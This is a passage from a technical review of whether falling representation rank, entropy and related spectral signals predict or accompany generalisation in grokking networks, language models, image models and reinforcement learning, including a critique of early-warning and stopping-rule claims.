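| Test accuracy | 100% | 0% |
| Covariance eigenvalues | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
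| Effective rank | 2 | 2 |
| Participation ratio | 2 | 2 |
| Variance within each class, unseen questions | 0 | 0 |

The eigenvalues are the same whether we measure them on all 25 questions, only the training questions or only the unseen ones. In a layer of width 128, both networks would have a normalised entropy of log 2 / log 128, or about 0.14, which is close to the 0.15 that Truong and colleagues measured in their control network. A network with entropy that low could therefore have solved the task perfectly or failed completely.

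Even clustering measures that use labels can miss the error. All unseen questions with the same correct answer land on the same wrong point, so their variance is zero. A test for wave patterns would also find a clear wave, shifted by one place. Sakamoto and Sato's bound reflects the error. Each class mean is on the wrong side of a boundary, so the distance m is zero and the bound allows an error of 100%.

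A real network would probably not shift every answer in the same way. If the three unseen questions for each answer instead landed on three different wrong points, with each point used equally often overall, the effective rank would still be 2 and test accuracy would still be zero. The variance within each class would now be high, but measuring it requires knowing the correct answers.

We can't detect the error from the spectrum because the covariance matrix is a sum over questions. Swapping the representations of any two questions leaves that sum unchanged, and so leaves the entropy, effective rank and participation ratio unchanged. These measures reflect how many directions the representations use, but not whether each question has the right representation. They can predict generalisation only if, in a given type of network and task, the representations usually narrow when the network is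 learning the rule.

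## Falling rank in language models, self-supervised learning and reinforcement learning

In small networks that learn arithmetic, a falling rank often accompanies generalisation, though the fall sometimes comes too late to predict generalisation. But researchers who train image networks without labels treat low rank as a symptom of failure, and in reinforcement learning a falling rank often accompanies worse play. In large language models, the rank falls, rises and falls again within a single training run.

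### Collapse, expansion and compression in language models

Li and colleagues followed OLMo-2 and Pythia models through pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. At each checkpoint, they ran 15,000 passages of web text through the model and recorded the last layer's activations at the final token. They call their measure RankMe, but compute effective rank from the covariance eigenvalues instead of the singular values.

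The training loss fell almost steadily, but the effective rank collapsed while the learning rate was still ramping up, then grew two- to threefold, then declined again. Pythia models of all sizes from 160 million to 12 billion weights showed this pattern, and OLMo-2 7B went through a further rise and fall later in training. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) reports the same drop, recovery and late decrease in Pythia-1.4B, using a different measure of dimensionality.

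The initial collapse seems to come from starting with random weights. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) compared two networks learning to model time series. The network that started with random weights collapsed in nearly all of its 28 layers and then expanded, while the one that started as a trained language model showed no initial collapse.

Li and colleagues link each phase to different abilities. Soon after the collapse, at step 1,000, OLMo-2 7B continued most prompts by repeating a word or phrase. During the expansion, the Pythia models' predictions grew more like those of an n-gram model, which predicts each token from how often it followed the same few tokens in the training text. In 72% of cases, this n-gram model used a context of at most four tokens. Li and colleagues treat the resemblance as a measure of memorisation. It peaked near the end of the expansion,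 then levelled off or fell slightly.

Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved during both the expansion and the later compression. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions without answer options, rose suddenly at about the time memorisation levelled off, so most of its improvement came during compression. Li and colleagues suggest that the models first learn short word patterns and then learn to use longer contexts.

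They reproduced the three phases in a small linear model, where the features are Θx and the scores for the possible answers are WΘx. Under suitable starting conditions, each singular value σᵢ of the features and of W changes at a rate proportional to its own size:

|dσᵢ/dt| ∝ σᵢ

Strong directions change fastest. The model learns common answers first, and its effective rank grows as it becomes more confident about them. It then has to fit rare answers into the same few dimensions, and it does this mostly by reusing the strongest direction, which lowers the effective rank. This rise and fall requires some answers to be more common than others and the model to have fewer dimensions than there are answers. If either condition is missing, the rank grows and then levels off.

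Li and colleagues suggest that the phases may help explain grokking, but the mechanism behind them doesn't carry over to addition modulo 97. All 97 answers are equally common in that task, and a layer of width 128 has more dimensions than there are answers. The compression in those networks must have another cause.

The final compression may also depend on a model's size. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) measured how much information representations keep about the input and the output, which is a different quantity from rank. The representations of a model with 7 billion weights expanded and then compressed towards the theoretical optimum, while those of a model with 1 billion weights completed the expansion but then drifted slowly away from it.

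### Whether a phase forecasts a new ability

On this evidence, falling effective rank accompanies the improvement in TriviaQA accuracy but doesn't predict it. The peak in rank might come before accuracy starts to rise, but Li and colleagues don't report that it does. An observer could recognise the peak only after the rank had fallen for some time, and the rank can rise again after a peak, as it did in OLMo-2 7B.

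Across checkpoints of the five Pythia models, the correlations between rank and SciQ accuracy range from −0.64 to −0.89, so lower rank went with higher accuracy. But accuracy also improved while rank was rising, so the negative sign must come mainly from the final decline in rank. Accuracy and rank both drift steadily during that decline, so a strong correlation is weak evidence, as it was for entropy and Fourier alignment.

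Another of their experiments makes it doubtful that concentrating representations in a few directions improves the answers. They deleted either the strongest directions or all the others from trained models' representations, then measured SciQ accuracy again. Guessing among the four options would give 25%.

| Model | All directions | Without the top 50 | Only the top 50 | Only the top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
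| Pythia-1B | 83.8% | 83.5% | 31.8% | 22.5% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.6% | 90.6% | 32.7% | 20.2% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 97.0% | 97.0% | 30.8% | 15.5% |

The models answered the questions equally well without their 50 strongest directions, but did hardly better than guessing with only those 50. An effective rank computed from eigenvalues depends mostly on the strongest directions, so it can fall substantially because of changes in directions the model doesn't need for these questions.

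Li and colleagues call their findings primarily correlational, and they had only one training run of each model. The single runs matter because *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found that abilities can appear suddenly and at random during training. The study used five small Pythia models, with ten seeds each, and linked the jumps to the moment when a model learns the attention patterns a task needs. It also cites earlier work where models of the same size either reliably solved a task or failed completely, depending on the seed. If all seeds go through the same three phases, the phases can't be used to predict which seeds will succeed. Measuring rank in those Pythia runs would be a good way to test this.

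A fixed threshold would also be hard to choose because rank depends on earlier training. In *Logic Before Language* (2026), models trained on formal logic before ordinary text had a much lower RankMe during the middle and later stages of pretraining. Billa's task-by-task test on Pythia found that falls in rank did not reliably come before improvements on a task.

### How post-training changes the rank

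After pretraining, developers usually train a model further to follow instructions and give better answers. Li and colleagues tracked the effective rank of Tülu 3.1, a model with 8 billion weights, through three such stages. The rank rose steadily while the model imitated example answers, and rose again while the model learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It fell during reinforcement learning, when the model received rewards for answers that a program could check.

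This last fall in rank came with better results when the model had few attempts at each problem, and worse results when it had many. On a set of competition mathematics problems, 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning increased the share that the model solved at least once in 16 attempts, but reduced the share it solved at least once in 256. The lower-rank model explored fewer different solutions. Nobody varied the rank separately from the training method, so the lower rank may simply reflect this loss of variety.

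### Choosing image networks by their rank

Self-supervised learning trains a network without labels. In a common version for images, the network sees two altered copies of each picture and learns to represent them similarly. It could do this by giving every picture the same representation, which would be useless. In a milder form of this failure, the representations occupy only a few directions, so researchers worry when the rank is low.

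Garrido and colleagues tested RankMe on 110 such networks, trained with five methods. They computed the measure from 25,600 images, using the output of the projector, a set of extra layers that developers discard after training. They then measured how accurate a simple classifier was on 11 datasets when it used each network's representations. For a given method, higher rank generally went with higher accuracy.

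The RankMe paper next used the measure to choose training settings such as the learning rate. Choosing the setting with the highest rank, rather than using labelled images to choose, lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than half a percentage point on average. The largest drop in the main comparison was 1.3 points.

Their theoretical argument explains why low rank can limit performance. Let Z contain the representations and Y the target outputs. A linear classifier produces P = ZW + 1bᵀ, whose rank is at most one more than the rank of Z. If P has rank R, its squared error satisfies

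‖Y − P‖² ≥ Σ_{r>R} σᵣ(Y)²

where σᵣ(Y) are the singular values of the targets. A low-rank representation can't reproduce targets that vary in many directions. But high rank doesn't guarantee that the extra directions are useful. Garrido and colleagues describe it as necessary but not sufficient, and recommend comparing only networks trained by the same method.

The relation is much weaker across a broad range of networks. Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*, tested 260 vision models. Unlike Garrido and colleagues, they measured the representations before the projector, because public models rarely include the projector. The table gives rank correlations with the accuracy of a linear classifier.

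| Dataset | RankMe | RankMe divided by width | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.24 | −0.14 | −0.60 |
| ImageNet | 0.22 | −0.05 | −0.63 |
| Food-101 | 0.38 | −0.10 | −0.37 |
| Flowers-102 | 0.09 | −0.20 | −0.76 |
| Places-365 | 0.46 | 0.01 | −0.18 |
| EuroSAT | 0.42 | −0.55 | −0.21 |

Dividing RankMe by the layer's width almost entirely removes its positive relation with accuracy, so much of that relation may arise because wider networks have both higher rank and higher accuracy. In the same models, better accuracy went with a higher effective rank but a lower intrinsic dimension (last column), so the sign of the relation depends on how we count dimensions.

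In speech models, a version of RankMe correlated well with later performance. But *Towards Early Prediction of Self-Supervised Speech Model Performance* (2025) points out that the original study did not compare it with the pretraining loss, which is available anyway.

Choosing between finished networks also differs from following one network through training. *LiDAR* (2023) found that RankMe correlated poorly with performance for most of the models it examined and did not identify the best point in a training run. *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (Kakati, 2026) gives a clearer example. Kakati trained small networks on synthetic images generated from three known factors, then tested how well a linear readout could recover those factors at each checkpoint.

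In nine of ten runs with the default settings, the readout's accuracy rose, then dropped sharply and did not return to its peak. RankMe increased over the same period. In every run where accuracy declined, the checkpoint with the highest RankMe came at or after the start of the decline. Choosing that checkpoint lost a median of 0.21 in R² (the share of variance that the readout explains), no better than taking the last checkpoint. RankMe does not subtract the mean, but the rank still rose in 11 of 13 runs after Kakati subtracted it, so this omission does not fully explain the rise.

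### Small language models that get worse

In small language models, a late collapse accompanies worse performance. In *Why do small language models underperform?*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) found that Pythia models with up to 410 million weights became worse at predicting text late in training. The 160-million-weight model's accuracy on two sets of science questions fell between its best and final checkpoints, from 79.6% to 73.4% on SciQ and from 46.5% to 43.2% on ARC-easy.

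Godey and colleagues measured the average cosine similarity between last-layer representations, which rose abruptly at about the time performance fell. They also tracked the singular values of the unembedding matrix, using the divergence of their normalised distribution from a uniform one. For a matrix with d singular values, this divergence is

D = log d − H

where H is the spectral entropy, so the effective rank is d × exp(−D). In the small models, the singular values became more and more even until one suddenly grew much larger than the rest. The effective rank therefore rose for most of training and collapsed at about the same time as performance. Larger models showed no such pattern.

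The collapse and the decline roughly coincided, but Godey and colleagues don't report that the collapse came first, or give a correlation coefficient. The 410-million-weight model also got worse, even though only models with 160 million weights or fewer had highly similar last-layer representations.

They attribute the problem to the limited width of small models. A language model has to score tens of thousands of possible next tokens, but the matrix of scores across all contexts can't have a higher rank than the model's width. To test this limit, they froze several language models and trained new unembedding matrices of capped rank. Performance worsened noticeably when the cap was below about 1,000, whatever the size of the model. They also built tables of next-token frequencies from real text. Approximating these with 1,000 to 2,000 dimensions halved the error, but it became negligible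 only at 10,000 to 15,000.

*Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) tests language models trained with a limited output rank. After 5 billion tokens, the average benchmark score was 40.1 with 32 dimensions, 47.5 with 256 and 48.3 with 1,024. These results show that too few output dimensions hurt a language model, but they don't explain why a small model should get worse after reaching its best performance, since its width stays the same throughout training. A more direct test of the cause would be to prevent the late collapse and check whether performance still falls.

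Li and colleagues also report their three phases in Pythia models with fewer than 1 billion weights. A late fall in rank accompanied better answers in the larger models, but in the smallest ones it may overlap with the decline that Godey and colleagues describe. Someone who saw only the rank could not tell whether the model was improving or declining.

### Feature rank in reinforcement learning

In value-based reinforcement learning, a network estimates the total future reward Q(s, a) of taking action *a* in state *s*. It usually learns from targets that depend on its own earlier estimates:

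y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, γ discounts later rewards, and the maximum is over the next actions a′. Using earlier estimates in this way is called bootstrapping.

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured the rank of the activations in the layer before the output as the number of singular values, starting with the largest, needed to reach 99% of their total. When networks learned Atari games from recorded play, this rank often fell to between 20 and 100 out of 512, and scores generally fell with it. The rank did not collapse when they replaced the bootstrapped targets with the rewards that actually followed.

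To keep the rank high, they added a penalty on the difference between the squares of the largest and smallest singular values of the activations, σ_max² − σ_min². The results depended on the learning algorithm and on whether the network collected new data by playing:

| Algorithm | Data | Median change in score |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | Recorded play | +74.5% (better in 16 of 16 games) |
| CQL | Recorded play | +14.1% (better in 11 of 16 games) |
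| Rainbow | New play | +20.6% |
| DQN | New play | −11.5% |

The gains are large, but they may not all come from the higher rank. A network can reduce this penalty, like Kazanskii's, by shrinking its activations without raising its rank.

Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL*, tested the relation between rank and score across many more settings. Higher rank went with higher Atari scores in a narrow range of settings, but the relation disappeared and almost reversed in a broader range. The relation was strong in networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, but mostly absent in networks with tanh units. Switching to tanh also raised the rank by about 67, so comparing rank across architectures could easily mislead.

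They also found phases similar to those in language models. The rank often collapsed to a single digit within a few updates without harming performance, then rose as the network learned more complex play. In some runs it collapsed again much later, often along with the score. A low final rank could result from either too little training or too much, because a network with a low learning rate might not yet have left the first phase, while one with a high learning rate might already have reached the last.

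Later work treats low rank as one symptom of plasticity loss, in which a network gradually becomes less able to learn new things. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists low rank alongside inactive units and a sharply curved loss surface. *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025) reports that several kinds of network, trained on 40 successive image-classification tasks, performed worse as their effective rank fell and their units became frozen or duplicated.

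The cause of plasticity loss is still unclear. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) attributes it to a collapse in the spectrum of the Hessian rather than the activations, and proposes a regulariser that does at least as well as existing remedies. According to *AltNet* (2025), penalties on large weights sometimes make rank collapse worse. But in grokking experiments, moderate weight decay usually helps.

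### Why lower rank can go with better or worse results

One likely reason is that tasks need different numbers of dimensions. Addition modulo 97 has a compact solution built from a few waves. Predicting text requires many distinctions that don't fit one simple rule, and an image network has to preserve information for tasks it wasn't trained on. A network whose targets keep changing may later need dimensions it has already discarded.

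This is an interpretation. The experiments with rank limits support part of it by showing that language models need many output dimensions, but none of these studies varies the breadth of a task while keeping the network and training method the same. Even on a narrow task, a network may need spare dimensions while it learns. Capping their rank from the start often made Mehendale and Chopra's transformers fail, although most of the caps were high enough for the finished solution.

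Changing targets can't fully explain the fall in rank in reinforcement learning either. Kumar and colleagues still saw the rank collapse when they restarted the network from new random weights for each set of targets, which removes the effect of having learned earlier ones. This suggests that bootstrapping itself is a cause of the collapse.

A more direct test would be to train the same network on one modular rule, then on two, four and eight unrelated rules at once, and measure its rank when it generalises. If breadth explains the difference in sign, the rank at generalisation should rise with the number of rules, and a cap on rank that is harmless for one rule should prevent the network from learning eight.

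## Why the studies disagree about what comes first

Even in small networks that learn arithmetic, where a fall in rank usually accompanies generalisation, researchers have dated the fall anywhere from 264,300 steps before the jump to 18,000 steps after it. The table compares their definitions, ordered from the longest lead to the longest lag.

| Study | Measured on | What counts as the collapse | Onset (test accuracy) | Seeds | Runs that did not generalise | Result in steps |
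|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazanskii, plain network | Deepest hidden activations | Participation ratio below half its initial value | 99.9% in ten checks running | 4 | None in the timing analysis | Lead of 264,300 |
| Mehendale and Chopra, transformer | W_in weights | Start of the second fall in effective rank | 95% | 29 | 7 | Lead of 1,888 |
| Truong and colleagues, transformer | Last-layer activations | Entropy down by more than 0.05 within 1,000 steps | 99% | 10 | 1 plain network | Lead of 1,020 |
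| Yunis and colleagues, transformer | All weight matrices | Sharp fall in effective rank, read from plots | Drop in validation loss | 1 shown | Runs without weight decay | Same time |
| Mehendale and Chopra, transformer | W_in weights | Steepest point of the second fall | 95% | 29 | 7 | Lag of 905 |
| Mehendale and Chopra, plain network | First-layer weights | Effective rank below 99% of its maximum | 95% | 15 | 5 with shuffled answers | Lag of 6,400 |
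| Truong, plain network | Embedding weights | 90% of the remaining fall complete | 90% | 6 per setting | None in the timing analysis | Lag of 18,000 |

The rows near the top mostly give the time when the fall begins, while the bottom row gives the time when it ends. The top row also uses the strictest accuracy criterion and the bottom row the loosest, which widens the gap between them. The main exception is Mehendale and Chopra's plain network, where even the beginning of the fall comes late.

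### One invented run

This invented run loosely resembles those of Mehendale and Chopra's transformers. The network has memorised its training data by step 300, and a researcher then records its test accuracy and the effective rank of one weight matrix.

| Step | Test accuracy | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 3% | 60 |
| 9,000 | 10% | 60 |
| 10,000 | 35% | 58 |
| 11,000 | 75% | 55 |
| 12,000 | 95% | 50 |
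| 13,000 | 97% | 41 |
| 14,000 | 98% | 35 |
| 15,000 | 99% | 31 |
| 16,000 | 100% | 28 |
| 18,000 | 100% | 25 |
| 20,000 | 100% | 23 |
| 30,000 | 100% | 20 |

The rank falls from 60 to 20. The first check below 60 comes at step 10,000, and the largest drop between two checks ends at step 13,000. By step 14,000 the rank has passed the halfway point of 40, and by step 20,000 it has completed 90% of the fall. Combining these four dates with three possible accuracy levels gives twelve answers:

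| Onset | Start of the fall | Steepest point | Halfway point | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% accuracy | Lag of 1,000 | Lag of 4,000 | Lag of 5,000 | Lag of 11,000 |
| 95% accuracy | Lead of 2,000 | Lag of 1,000 | Lag of 2,000 | Lag of 8,000 |
| 99% accuracy | Lead of 5,000 | Lead of 2,000 | Lead of 1,000 | Lag of 5,000 |

Two research groups could study the same network and both be right, even if one reported that the rank fell 5,000 steps before generalisation and the other reported that it fell 11,000 steps after. A fall that comes before generalisation is also less useful than it looks, because test accuracy is already 35% when the rank starts to fall and 98% when the rank is halfway through its fall.

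The result also depends on other choices, such as how long accuracy has to stay high. In one run on the bracket task from *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, test accuracy first passed 98% at step 900 but did not stay there for three checks in a row until step 11,900. Xu's alarm, which responds to the curvature of the loss surface, also went off at step 900. It therefore leads by 11,000 steps if accuracy has to hold for three checks, but has no lead if one check is enough.

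Truong and colleagues blame a similar detail for the five jumps they missed on permutations. They looked for a fall within a 1,000-step window, which is long for networks that generalised after 4,380 steps on average. A shorter window might have caught more of the jumps, but might also have raised more false alarms.

Even with the same activations and the same formula, the result can depend on the order in which the researcher lists the answers. Sivasankar looked for shared waves in networks that multiply modulo 97. When the answers were ordered by their discrete logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition, the signal came before the onset in all 20 runs. It came first in only three runs when they were in numerical order, and in none when the order was random.

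The fall may not have a sharp beginning either. *Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz et al., 2026) measured how easily a simple classifier could separate the representations of different answers on modular addition, permutations and parity. The representations improved gradually before test accuracy rose, but the output layer was still too closely fitted to the training examples for accuracy to reflect the improvement. If the change is gradual, when it "starts" depends mostly on how small a change a researcher counts.

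### Differences that definitions can't explain

Some results would still conflict even if every study used the same definitions. In Mehendale and Chopra's plain network, the rank was still rising slightly when test accuracy reached 95%, so no definition of a fall would place it before that point. In their transformer, the rank was already falling by then.

Xu found a similar difference between tasks by measuring how much of the weights' movement since the start of training lay along a single direction. In one seed on the bracket task, this share began to drop 2,300 steps before the onset. On SCAN, the command-translation task, it kept rising through and after the onset. The two networks also differed in architecture and learning rate, so the task may not be the cause.

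Normalisation layers can also reverse the order. Truong found that 87% of the embedding's compression came before the onset in a transformer without LayerNorm, but only 25% did in the same transformer with LayerNorm. If the rank falls steadily, it reaches its halfway point before the onset in the first network and after it in the second, even though the matrix, formula and accuracy level used to measure them are the same.

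The early shrinkage caused by weight decay is a separate fall, and counting it makes the collapse appear to happen earlier. Suppose the matrix in the invented run started at an effective rank of 100, and weight decay brought it down to 60 by step 4,000. The fall from 100 to 20 would then be half complete 8,000 steps before test accuracy reaches 95%, and the share of the fall that comes before the onset would rise from 25% to 62.5%. Mehendale and Chopra excluded this early fall by leaving out the early steps, but the right cutoff depends on the learning rate and weight decay.

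Measuring activations instead of weights seems to explain less of the disagreement than one might expect. In Truong's transformers, the rank was higher at the onset than at the end of training in both the weights and the activations, wherever he measured it. Shehper and Vaswani (2026), in *A Training-Time Diagnostic for Generalization via the Log-Alignment Ratio*, found the same in the last layer. They trained two-layer transformers on 12 tasks with five seeds each, and combined the two spectra in one measure:

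LAR = 1 + ½ logₙ Σᵢ pᵢqᵢ

Here n is the layer's width, pᵢ is direction i's share of the unembedding matrix's squared singular values, and qᵢ is the same direction's share of the squared activations entering that matrix. If p and q are both spread evenly over the same k directions, the sum is 1/k and k = n^(2(1 − LAR)).

The weights and activations concentrated on nearly the same directions, and both were more concentrated at the end of training than at the onset. The measure also rose in the four tasks that never generalised, but it ended lower than in those that did, at 0.65 or less (0.65 is about 30 directions at width 128). These results describe how the fall ends. Finding out whether activations start to narrow before weights do would require measuring when each starts in the same run.

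Some studies may also describe a different kind of delay. Chou and colleagues concluded that a known example of late generalisation on handwritten digits was an artefact of an unusual training setup, which made the representations worse early on. Fan and colleagues used a similar setup, with starting weights eight times the usual size, so their rank curves may not be comparable with those from modular arithmetic.

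The results of the interventions conflict most clearly. Kazanskii's penalty on weaker activation directions made networks generalise many times faster, while Mehendale and Chopra's rank caps delayed or prevented generalisation. Xu also restricted training to a few dimensions by removing the part of each gradient outside the main directions of an earlier run. This delayed the onset of generalisation from about step 2,900 to step 4,500 on the bracket task and, in Xu's earlier work, prevented generalisation on modular arithmetic. The delay on brackets is weak evidence because, at that learning rate, runs without the restriction started to generalise anywhere from step 2,900 to step 7,500, depending on the seed.

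Different accuracy thresholds can't explain why one run failed and another succeeded quickly, but differences in what the experiments restricted, and when, may. The caps limited a weight matrix from the first step, while Kazanskii's penalty acted on activations from step 2,000 and could also shrink them. Applying a cap and a scale-free version of the penalty to the same network, both from step 2,000, would show whether the target or the timing matters.

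### What a fair test of prediction needs

To test whether rank predicts the jump, a researcher has to choose the matrix, formula, alarm threshold and accuracy level before looking at the test runs. The researcher can use earlier runs to set the threshold but has to score the predictions on new ones. The alarm can use only measurements made so far, which rules out Mehendale and Chopra's definition of when the fall starts.

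The new runs also have to include some that never generalise, if possible with the same settings as the successful ones. If every failed run had weaker weight decay, the alarm might only be detecting the weight decay, which is already known from the training script. Failed seeds at the same settings are hard to collect, though, and Mehendale and Chopra had only one among 30.

A false-alarm rate needs many such runs. If an alarm stays silent in all n controls, the upper 95% limit on its true false-alarm rate is

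1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With seven controls, this limit is 35%. Getting it below 5% would take 59 controls without a single false alarm.

Finally, the signal has to predict when generalisation will jump in a new run more accurately than a forecast based on elapsed time alone, namely the median onset time of earlier runs.

### A test that counts false alarms

*Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, by Wang, Ying and Kanamori, meets several of these conditions. They trained two-layer transformers on addition modulo 97 for up to 6,000 steps and defined the onset as the point when test accuracy reached 99%. Every two steps, they recorded the probability the network assigned to the correct answer on each of 100 fixed training questions. They summarised these probabilities with 19 numbers, fitted a linear model to how the numbers changed within each 500-step window, and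 measured the linear model's error. A large error means that the network's outputs are changing in a way a linear rule can't describe.

Their alarm goes off when the error exceeds ten times the run's own baseline in two consecutive windows. They applied this rule to new seeds:

| Rule | Jumps caught in time | False alarms | Median lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5 times the baseline once | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 steps |
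| Above 10 times the baseline twice running | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 steps |
| Above 20 times the baseline once | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | Not given |

The main rule (middle row) gave 11 alarms. Four came before the jump (36%), one came after it, and six were false. Since 29% of all runs generalised (5 of 17), an alarm was only slightly better than the base rate at predicting a jump, and even that improvement is uncertain with so few runs. The 95% interval is 21% to 79% for the false-alarm rate and 142 to 2,426 steps for the median lead. On an older set of seeds, the same rule gave no alarms, although five of the 16 runs generalised.

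The controls have two weaknesses. Wang and colleagues trained each seed at five levels of weight decay, so the 12 failed runs were most likely those at the three weakest levels. If so, weight decay alone could have separated the successful runs from the failed ones almost perfectly. This may be why the size of the weights separated them so well in another of their comparisons, with a score of 0.98 where guessing would give 0.5. The failed runs might also have generalised with more training, since some networks without weight decay did so after more than 500,000 steps.

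Step count alone would have been hard to improve on as a predictor of generalisation in this experiment. At a weight decay of 1, the onset came at step 3,398 on average, with a standard deviation of 361. An alarm that always went off at step 2,330 would have come before nearly every onset, by an average of 1,068 steps, and its lead would have varied much less.

This method doesn't measure the rank of representations. When Wang and colleagues applied it to hidden activations, it raised no alarm in any of four runs that generalised. They attribute the missing alarms to the method, which works best on a single number per question, so the activations may still contain a warning.

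### Curvature and Fourier signals

Researchers have proposed other early signs of a jump in generalisation besides rank, including one that compares distances between classes with distances within them. Two of the best documented are based on the curvature of the loss surface and on shared waves in the hidden units.

| Signal | Task | Came before the onset | Lead in steps | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
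| Curvature (Xu) | SCAN | 11 of 12 | 800 to 112,000 | No rate for the lead tables |
| Curvature (Xu) | Brackets | 15 of 15 | 200 to 65,000 | No rate for the lead tables |
| Shared waves (Sivasankar) | Multiplication modulo 59 | 19 of 20 | Mean 1,960 | No failed runs |
| Shared waves (Sivasankar) | Multiplication modulo 97 | 17 of 20 | Mean 1,237 | No failed runs |
| Shared waves (Sivasankar) | Multiplication modulo 113 | 13 of 20 | Mean 405 | No failed runs |

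To measure curvature, Xu takes two small batches of training examples, A and B, and updates the weights first on A and then on B. Xu then starts again from the same weights and reverses the order. If the gradients stay the same over such short distances, both orders lead to the same weights. The signal is the difference between the two results, divided by the sizes of the two steps:

D = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖ηg_A‖ ‖ηg_B‖)

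The alarm goes off when D exceeds both 20 and ten times its early value. The onset requires 98% test accuracy for three checks in a row.

Most of the curvature leads are longer than the 1,000 to 1,900 steps measured for entropy and rank in transformers, but a fixed alarm at step 1,000 would have come before all 27 onsets, while the curvature signal came before 26. Most of the variation in the lead comes from the learning rate, which Xu varied a hundredfold or more on each task. On SCAN, the curvature alarms came between steps 700 and 3,000, while the onsets ranged from step 1,700 to 115,000.

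Xu also reports that the lead on SCAN follows a power law in the onset step, with an exponent of 1.18 (R² = 0.99). But the lead is the onset step minus the alarm step, and the alarms come so early that the onset step largely determines the lead. The fixed alarm at step 1,000 gives almost the same fit on the same 11 runs, with an exponent of 1.21 and an R² of 0.985.

Xu compared runs with and without weight decay, but the lead tables include only runs that generalised. In Xu's earlier work on modular arithmetic, curvature grew 30- to 50-fold in networks that did not generalise. That is well above the tenfold rise required by the alarm rule, so only the rule's other condition, an absolute threshold of 20, could have prevented false alarms in those networks.

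Sivasankar's controls measure how high the signal is before any learning. With the answers in discrete-logarithm order modulo 97, 5% of untrained networks scored above 0.24, compared with about 0.02 for random noise. A threshold based on noise could therefore have been crossed before training began. Sivasankar used a threshold of 0.5 and required the signal to stay above it for 500 steps. On one of the other tasks, the 500-step requirement reduced the number of runs with an early signal from 17 to 10 out of 20.

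Only one of Sivasankar's 180 networks failed to generalise, so the experiment can't give a false-alarm rate. The timing of the signal was a poor predictor of when the jump came. Sivasankar suggests that a useful predictor would also have to track how quickly the network loses its memorised solution. Mehendale and Chopra's loss, measured with the wave frequencies removed, tracks this, but calculating it requires already knowing the final frequencies.

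## Using the signal to stop training

Someone might stop training because the network has finished generalising, because it will never generalise, or because its accuracy is about to fall, and each reason requires different evidence.

A signal for stopping training once generalisation is complete should come at the jump or after it. An earlier signal can warn of the jump, but a run stopped at that point hasn't generalised yet. Mehendale and Chopra's steepest fall in rank came about 900 steps after test accuracy reached 95%, so it would be a better stopping signal than one that comes 1,000 steps too soon. To test such a rule, researchers have to use it to stop runs and report how accurate the networks were at that point. They also have to include runs that never generalise, since the rule could stop those as if they had generalised.

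A rule that abandons runs showing no drop in rank or entropy may end slow runs that would have generalised. To find out how often this happens, researchers have to keep training such runs long after the rule would have ended them and count how many generalise.

Testing whether the signal can be used to stop training before accuracy falls requires runs that continue far beyond the jump in generalisation. Some of these runs must lose accuracy and others must keep it, because otherwise the test can't show whether the signal distinguishes them.

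### The claimed saving of 86%

Truong and colleagues write that stopping training within 1,000 steps of the entropy crossing its threshold could keep the final accuracy and potentially save 86% of the training budget. Their budget was 50,000 steps and generalisation began at step 14,360 on average, so stopping at that onset saves about 71%. To save 86%, a run would have to end at step 7,000, but even the fastest of the five seeds they list needed 9,200 steps to generalise. The 86% figure probably comes from their forecast's reported lead, which is 86% of the time to the onset, not of the budget.

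Even the 71% saving assumes that the alternative is to train for all 50,000 steps without checking test accuracy. The paper's own runs seem to have ended much sooner. The ten runs produced 1,556 measurements, 1,436 of them before the onset. At one measurement per 100 steps, the runs averaged 14,360 steps before the onset, which exactly matches the reported average, and about 1,200 steps after it. The entropy figures give a similar estimate, since a further fall of 0.039 at 0.000036 per step takes about 1,100 steps. If the runs did end that early, a check on test accuracy most likely stopped them soon after they generalised. The entropy rule would then have saved about 8% of the steps taken.

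The paper reports no runs that the rule stopped, so we don't know how accurate the networks would have been. On average, the entropy signal came 1,020 steps before test accuracy reached 99%. Waiting the full 1,000 steps would therefore end a typical run just before it reached that level, and stopping immediately could end it much earlier, while accuracy was still rising. In the plain network that never generalised, entropy fell far below the threshold, so the rule would have stopped the run with test accuracy near zero.

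Setting the entropy threshold also requires test accuracy, because the threshold is the average entropy at which earlier runs reached 99%. Anyone who can set it already has labelled test questions and could use those to decide when to stop. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* describes a rule that stops a run when test accuracy has been at least 98% for three checks in a row. A single check isn't enough at high learning rates, where accuracy can swing above and below 98% without settling.

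Stopping as soon as validation accuracy levels off can mean missing later improvements. Jeffares and van der Schaar cite work in which networks trained past that point became more robust to deliberately misleading inputs or more accurate on data unlike their training data. Someone who cares about those qualities has to measure them directly before deciding to stop.

### A stopping test with class distances

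Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, did test a stopping rule. The signal is not a measure of rank. It compares how far apart the classes are with how widely the examples in each class scatter, using the last-layer representations of held-out questions:

ILDR = (mean of ‖μ_c − μ_c′‖² over all pairs of classes) / (mean over classes of the average ‖zᵢ − μ_c‖²)

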